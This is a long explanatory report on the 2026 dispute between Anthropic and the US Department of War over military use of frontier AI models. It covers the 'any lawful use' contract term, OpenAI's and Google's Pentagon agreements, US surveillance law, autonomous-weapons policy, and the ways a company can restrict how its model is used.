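# Military Use of Frontier AI Models: State Security, Company Usage Limits and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons

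## How frontier models reached classified networks and why a dispute broke out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The same models that draft emails and write software for the public can also sort intelligence reports, translate foreign documents and help plan military operations. US defence and intelligence agencies have used them since 2024, partly on closed networks that carry secret information.

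In early 2026 the arrangement broke down publicly. The US Department of Defense, which has gone by the name Department of War since a September 2025 executive order, wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose model Claude had been the first to reach the classified networks, refused to lift its ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and strike targets without a human decision. The department declared the company a supply chain risk and spent the next seven months replacing it.

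The dispute involved four conflicting demands. The military wants security, which means having the best tools available, knowing they will work when a commander needs them, and having no supplier that can refuse halfway through an operation. The company wants to limit what its product does, partly because it thinks it knows where the product fails and partly because it doesn't want to take part in some uses. The public, which pays for the work and may be among those watched, wants some reason to trust arrangements it cannot inspect. Many people also hold that a human must answer for a decision to kill. This is a demand about the ethics of weapons, and it would remain even if every company accepted all of the Pentagon's terms.

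### What the models do and where they run

Much military work with a frontier model looks like office work, in which someone enters a question or a set of documents and the model returns text. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the lawsuit it filed against the Pentagon and other agencies that March, mentions processing complex data quickly, spotting trends, reviewing documents and software engineering for cyber operations. If the customer connects a model to other software, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision. The company concedes in the same document that models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence and may answer the same question differently when asked twice.

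Even when language models do only office work, they can influence what people fire at. The Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence is the Maven Smart System, operated by the defence technology firm Palantir. Analysts use it to find and arrange satellite images and drone footage. People who know the system told the BBC that the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). Officials also used the tools to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

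IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes the Pentagon's three main networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified material and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information up to the secret level, and JWICS carries top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. An ordinary customer reaches Claude over the internet, on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. An analyst on an air-gapped network cannot do that, so somebody has to bring a copy of the model inside and run it there.

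Putting a frontier model on a classified network takes several parties. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business AWS announced the arrangement for Claude in November 2024, and the work is divided roughly as follows.

1. The model company trains the model. It may also train a special version for government customers.
2. A cloud provider supplies computers with government approval to hold secret data. The Pentagon grades such environments by "Impact Level": levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material, and level 6 goes up to secret. Palantir hosted Claude in a level 6 environment with support from AWS.
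3. A prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with the agency, builds the software that people actually use and links the model to their data. Here that was Palantir, with a product called the AI Platform.
4. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model before anyone may use it in operations.
5. Analysts and officers put it to work, usually as one component inside the contractor's software.

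The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe how the models are tested. Evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and with human answers. They repeat this for every new model, because a Claude model can't be updated like ordinary software and has to be replaced entirely. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. The company also needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

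After the handover, Anthropic cannot see what users type or alter the model. Palantir, the contractor between Anthropic and the soldier, has its own contract and its own interest in keeping the customer happy. An Anthropic employee who wanted to know what Claude did in a particular operation would therefore naturally ask someone at Palantir. According to the Pentagon, this happened in January 2026.

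### From Project Maven to Claude Gov

The Maven name dates from an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and a technology company. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to pull out, and some resigned. Google told staff in June that it would not renew the contract. Within a week, Pichai published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

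Google dropped that list in February 2025. By then Maven had long been running without Google, with Palantir as the leading contractor. The big AI companies were competing for defence work that many of their engineers had not wanted to do seven years before.

Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in supplying models to national security agencies. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), published that June, describes models that refuse less often when a user gives them classified material and that handle more of the languages and dialects important to intelligence work. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them, according to the announcement.

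The contract terms were looser too. Anthropic, like its rivals, has a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model. The version for the Pentagon's contractors allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was for two years. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector arm, described Google's agreement as building on a long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon. The government may spend up to the $200 million ceiling but is not obliged to spend any of it, so the figure cited in accounts of the dispute is a poor measure of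 how much money Anthropic had at stake.

The arrangement appeared to be working. In the Oxford analysis *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen notes that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the July award. The Pentagon had identified no security risk in the company's products, and apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers.

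### From the GenAI.mil talks to the designation

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified in-house platform for giving its staff commercial AI models. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over adding Claude to it. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the policy's restrictions but kept the two bans. Anthropic says the Pentagon then extended its demand from this platform to every existing and future use of Claude by the department. The ultimatum of February 2026 did cover all of these uses.

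At a meeting on 4 December that went badly, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if Claude could help to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two incompatible accounts of the reply. People close to the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had permitted missile defence. Michael later repeated his version in a court declaration, saying that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception. Both sides agree that an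 exception was possible, but they disagree over whether the contract would have included it from the start or officials would have had to call for it, which is the main issue for a military planner.

Emails and draft clauses went back and forth until early March. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which turned a bargaining position into policy. His explanation of what "responsible AI" now meant, printed by Tech Policy Press, included the line "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Six days after the order, Amodei sent Michael a long email proposing the company's guardrails. He wrote that they were based on how these particular models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military.

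Also in January, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude. DW noted that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment, and Claude's role in the raid is still unclear. A conversation afterwards damaged relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic flatly denied this, saying it had discussed no specific operations with the Pentagon, and nothing with partners beyond routine technical matters.

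Months of litigation have established little more. The Pentagon's evidence for the episode is Michael's statement that an unnamed executive made a comment to a software vendor. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out, the record does not show whether the worry was about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the raid, or something else. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Still, the report understandably alarmed people who plan raids, because it suggested that a supplier might start asking questions during one.

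At this stage, the officials' objections went beyond the two bans. The official who spoke to Axios argued that there was a lot of uncertainty about what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a vendor or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking something. Another told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". The Axios source also admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because the other companies were "just behind" on specialised government work.

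On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account went unchallenged in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems and that allows the government to shut the supplier out. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

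Amodei (2026) answered on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". The statement listed what Claude already did for the military and accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It defended the two exceptions as narrow and pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wished.

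Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported that on the day of the deadline the Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in either of the forbidden ways but required its suppliers to allow all lawful purposes. If both sides meant what they said, they knew they disagreed only about who decides how the military may use AI.

At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others that depended on it. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that the company's true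 aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that, effective immediately, no firm doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, though Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet contacted it directly. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

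After the posts, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon made the decision public on 5 March, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the same day its chief information officer told all components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. One federal court has since struck down the 3 March designation, while another has upheld a parallel designation that the Pentagon made under a different statute.

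### How long Claude stayed in use

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the two posts, so the Pentagon began removing Claude just when it needed the model most. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), published in the first week of March, describes when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted.

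Replacing Anthropic's models took a while. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that the department would need more than a month before it could start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations. Later that month, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the bombing campaign. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

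The accounts diverge from September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Michael on 10 September saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model.

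Hegseth's six-month period ended in late August, and the March memorandum's 180 days ended on 1 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's intended end date for all Anthropic-related activity. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson repeated the statement in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

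The BBC had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors who work on AI with the Pentagon, had told it that the department was still using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Multiple sources said Claude was being used in Maven, which Michael said had moved off it months earlier. One source said employees had kept using Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the controversy.

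The two accounts are partly compatible. If a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude on 10 September, some use late in the month would be expected. They do contradict each other on Maven, where the evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Michael had an incentive to present the migration as quick and painless. Several of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and one who described the system knew it from a demonstration that Palantir had given earlier in the year. The Pentagon may have made other models available in Maven and counted the work as moved while some users stayed with Claude, but no official has said so. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said on the record that the time the removal took showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

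Even the October statement may be broader than the facts. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was starting to deploy Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to the transcript reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain activities, nor for "those things that they refuse to do". This answer is narrower than a claim to have stopped using Anthropic products.

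The replacements have also not yet satisfied everyone. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, where they could not build agents or connect the models to an inbox, so the complaint reflects more on the platform than on the models that replaced Claude there.

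Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it lost. The request was still open on 10 November, when Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* on a brief urging the judges to refuse it. A win would lift the remaining designation but would not by itself put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks, because the department may buy from whichever supplier it likes, which Anthropic has never disputed.

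## The phrase "any lawful use" and the agreements written around it

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, is mostly about speed. In it he set up seven fast-moving projects, told officials to field new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On the fifth page, in a passage redefining "responsible AI", he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

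Under an "any lawful use" term, the government may use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier gives up the right to set stricter limits. Hegseth did not define the phrase further. Three days later he said in a speech, quoted in a law-firm note on LexBlog, that the department would employ AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department". According to the note, the department had not yet released the contract language. Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines. The order applies to suppliers of translation software or supply forecasts as well as to Anthropic. Hegseth did not say whether it covered existing contracts.

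Procurement law had not required any of this. A supplier may restrict how agencies use its product, and according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the extent of the restriction depends on how the government buys the product and what the two sides negotiate. Hegseth's order binds the department's officials, so a company can still refuse the term, though it will probably lose the sale. OpenAI had faced the same demand as Anthropic over GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the company deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment before going ahead in February.

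Civilian agencies came close to adopting the same term. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that agencies across the government buy from, circulated a draft clause. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a supplier would have granted an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although the supplier would not have had to retrain it.

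Industry pushed back hard, and in June GSA published a revised clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision dropped the lawful-purpose licence and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) summarises its terms on data ownership, notice of model changes and deletion at the end of a contract, and describes the government's right simply as a licence to use the model. The lawful-use requirement therefore remains the Pentagon's own. Even there, the standard contract language that officials issued in October covers truthfulness and ideological neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

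### What the law allows with bought data

An "any lawful use" term restricts a model's use only as much as the law does. Suppose a military agency buys a year of phone location records from a data broker. The records come from ordinary apps, and each gives a device, a time and a place. The agency gives them to a frontier model with access to other databases. The model works out where each device is at night, matches the addresses to names, adds web-browsing records from another broker, and writes a profile of each person, covering where they work, which clinic or place of worship they visit, and whom they meet. An analyst could do this by hand for a few people, but a model could do it for everyone in the file, including many US residents who are not suspected of anything.

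The model's role in this example is hypothetical, but the government has made such purchases. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' GPS coordinates without a warrant, with its own lawyers' approval, and that a declassified 2022 report from the Director of National Intelligence's office described similar purchases across the government, including at the Pentagon. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans.

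The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the obvious obstacle. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that investigators generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But in that case the government had compelled the company to hand over the records. The usual argument for buying them is that a purchase on the open market is not a search. It is unclear whether that argument still holds after *Carpenter*. As Laperruque points out, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking the purchases constitutional, and no independent court has ruled on them.

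The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) provides for a special court to supervise wiretaps and certain other intelligence collection, but a broker can sell records to the government without a court order. Even where FISA applies, it permits broad collection. The government collected Americans' phone records nationwide for a decade under the act's business-records provision, and it still gathers the communications of thousands of Americans, potentially millions, without a warrant under Section 702.

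The agencies buy data under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that sets out what intelligence agencies may do. They treat any Americans in a bulk file as incidental, meaning the agency expected to collect their data but did not target them. Any president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

The model's next step is the least regulated. According to Laperruque, the government has long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, so searching data it already holds does not count, even when an official deliberately looks for an American. Internal rules on handling Americans' information limit some of this, but the executive branch writes those rules. Each step in the example therefore has a plausible legal defence, though most people would call the result mass surveillance.

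This is how the Pentagon and Anthropic could both be sincere. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold even if the government's lawyers found a use legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model assembled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the government has long used the word "surveillance" in the way he describes.

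### Limits on weapons that the Pentagon sets for itself

American statutes contain even less about autonomous weapons. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* counts only a few that limit which weapons the military may use. These include a ban on chemical and biological weapons and occasional restrictions on mines in spending bills, but none concerns AI. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, as to any others, and forbid attacks on civilians, but they do not expressly require a person to decide on each strike.

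The specific American rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that does not require a person to approve each strike and that a Secretary of War can rewrite. Hegseth's January memorandum told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. It also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute, which include those in the directive. None of this shows that anyone has waived the directive, but a contract that allows whatever the law and Pentagon policy allow will allow more if the department loosens its policy.

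### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February and published excerpts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI argues that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, because the contract is only one layer of protection. The company also runs the models solely in the cloud, with its own safety filters and its own cleared staff involved.

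The main clause lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", on condition that each use complies with applicable law, fits operational requirements and follows established protocols for safety and oversight. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) finds no real limit in these conditions. Applicable law repeats "lawful", the department decides what its operations require, and, according to the paper, no established protocols for such systems exist, so the department could set them. The last point is arguable because the Pentagon has procedures for testing software and weapons, though it also controls them.

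The contract and OpenAI's red line differ most on autonomous weapons. The red line has no exceptions, but the contract's weapons clause bars the department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose a commander wants the model to choose targets for a group of drones. If a rule requires human control over that use, the commander would already be breaking the rule, and the weapons clause makes it a breach of contract as well. If no rule requires it, the weapons clause doesn't apply and the main clause allows the use.

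The clause is still of some use to OpenAI, which says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. But the Pentagon decides which cases the clause covers. The ban on high-stakes decisions works the same way, since it applies only to decisions that existing rules already require a human to approve. It would not apply to a scoring system that no such rule covered.

The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, under which AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested before deployment, and a system that passes the tests may be deployed.

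For intelligence work, the department agreed to handle private information in compliance with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities, including directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. The February text would probably not have stopped the agency in the location example. If it had bought the file under the executive order, with a foreign intelligence purpose on record, it would say that it had complied with every listed authority and that its monitoring was constrained. A final clause allows use in domestic law enforcement only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 statute limiting the military's role in policing, and other laws permit.

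In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) explains why the Pentagon could accept this from OpenAI just after rejecting what looked like the same red lines from Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI defined its limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which leaves the government to interpret them and removes the risk of a supplier disabling the model during an operation. Tillipman writes that both sides might agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but that agreement lasts only as long as the government's interpretation stays the same.

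### Whether a change in the rules would loosen the contract

To address the worry that the Pentagon might rewrite its policies, OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet today's standards even if the rules change. When an X user asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, replied that OpenAI had intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

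Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording doesn't fix the law as it stood at signing. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis, regulators had encouraged healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. The banks' contracts obliged them to comply with all applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court read this as a duty to obey new laws too. They also cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost the free lifetime rail passes they had accepted in 1871 as a settlement for injuries, because Congress had since banned free passes. Parties who want to fix the law at signing use a "freezing clause", which appears mostly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI's excerpts don't contain one.

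The precedents support only part of this argument. In *Mottley*, Congress had forbidden what the contract promised, and no private agreement can override that. A congressional ban on autonomous weapons would likewise bind the Pentagon whatever OpenAI had signed. But the fear about OpenAI's contract is that the Pentagon will relax a rule while the contract is supposed to stay strict. The government can promise a supplier to do less than the law allows, as it did when it accepted Anthropic's two bans in 2025. In *Winstar* itself, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise to the banks. So OpenAI could have bargained for the standards of early 2026, and the question is whether it wrote them into the contract.

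The weapons clause apparently does not fix the rules on human control as of a particular date. The words "requires human control" have no date attached, and the natural reading is that they mean whatever the rules require when someone uses the system. OpenAI's best textual argument is that the sentence on testing gives a date for the directive, which would have been unnecessary if the parties meant any future version. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as merely describing current policy. Even if they are wrong, the date would fix only the testing requirements, and the rules on human control could still change with policy.

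Mulligan's reply is evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but she spoke for only one party to the contract. The unpublished parts could contain a freezing clause. Howard and Versweyveld acknowledge this possibility, though they find it hard to see why OpenAI would not publish the language that best supported its case.

Other lawyers read the excerpts similarly. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said the Pentagon had agreed only to obey the law and follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who formerly worked in the Justice Department's national security division, doubted that the terms substantively restricted the Pentagon. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said everything in the excerpt after "all lawful use" was window dressing.

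### The additions of 2 March

After the criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on surveillance to their agreement. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

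In the location example, this clause gives much better protection than anything in the February text because it explicitly mentions bought data and covers use as well as purchase. An agency that asked the model to profile Americans from the file would breach it on any ordinary reading, and could no longer defend itself by showing that the purchase was legal.

But the agency could instead buy a worldwide file to follow foreign targets, have the model sort all of it, and describe every American profile that came out as incidental. Special Operations Command could have described its purchase from the prayer app this way. Tillipman therefore thinks that "intentionally" may defeat the whole prohibition unless the contract defines surveillance or treats foreseeable incidental results as something to control. The Intercept recalls a precedent from March 2013, when James Clapper, then Director of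 National Intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not collect data on millions of Americans, or "not wittingly". Within months, documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that it did.

The government's narrow use of "surveillance" is also a problem, because analysing data it already holds would not count if the word covers only collection. Laperruque finds the clause's reference to "use" encouraging on this point, but notes that the laws the clause cites do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring". In FISA, "U.S. persons" covers citizens, permanent residents and some organisations, but not foreign students and temporary workers, who live in the United States and appear in the same location files.

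OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. If binding, this would keep the models away from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought the GPS data, but not from Special Operations Command, which is a combat command. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run a task for it, and what would happen in joint task forces. Carson did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would shut the models out of intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. OpenAI has published the two sentences on surveillance as contract language but has described the exclusion only in its own words. Mulligan said at the time that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

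### Google and the other suppliers

The Pentagon reached agreements with several other companies over the following weeks. The public knows much less about these agreements, and in most cases knows only that they exist and have broadly similar terms.

| Supplier | Lawful purposes | Veto over uses | Safety filters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | None in the published clauses; may terminate for breach | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Clauses the company published; redacted contract papers |
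| Google | "All lawful use" | No right to veto lawful operational decisions | Google must help adjust them on request | Press reports only, apart from a company statement |
| xAI | Similar terms | Not public | Not public | Press reports only |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Similar terms | Not public | Not public | Press reports only |

The Information broke the news of Google's deal with the Pentagon in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who confirmed the "all lawful use" term. Tom's Hardware reported contract language against two uses of the system, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to 9to5Google, the contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google's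 own statement closely follows the reported contract, committing the company to a "consensus" against the two uses without appropriate human oversight.

That wording is weaker than OpenAI's on surveillance. It leaves unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance supervised by a human would satisfy it. The reports also don't mention a clause like OpenAI's on bought data. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google still turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware noted that the company withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. But turning down such work doesn't give Google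 control over how the Pentagon uses a model it has already supplied.

The main evidence for the remaining companies is a sentence in Fortune (2026), which reported in May that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) still wrote only that the new deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in March that he expected some competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but he was guessing, and he was defending his own contract at the time.

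The only contract documents made public came from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, from the 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and their later amendments. All four companies agreed to help refine models for areas that included "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' red lines. It may, but "autonomous systems" can also cover an unarmed drone or a self-driving supply truck.

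OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their agreements for classified networks might. The government had not yet produced those agreements when The Intercept published in September.

The papers also bear on control of the filters, the clearest difference between OpenAI and Google. A version of OpenAI's contract from before the classified deal defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both parties signed a document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI had agreed to that version. OpenAI says the text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement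 omits it. The government's lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which covers only contracts now in force. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the disputed phrase, but the government redacted all of the section's text.

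## How a company can restrict use, and what it can enforce

A company can set limits on its model in the software as well as in the contract, which is why the phrase "minimal refusal rates" mattered. It has roughly five ways to do this. It can ban uses in the contract, train the model to refuse, keep the model on computers it controls, or put its own security-cleared staff beside the users. It can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and flag or block some of them. Most of these methods work less well, and some stop working, on a network the company cannot enter.

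Claude Gov is the best documented example because Anthropic's lawsuits put the technical details into court records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them in its August ruling, and the government disputed almost none of them.

### What a ban in the contract does

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work applied through contractors such as Palantir, which agreed to it when they built Claude into their platforms. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

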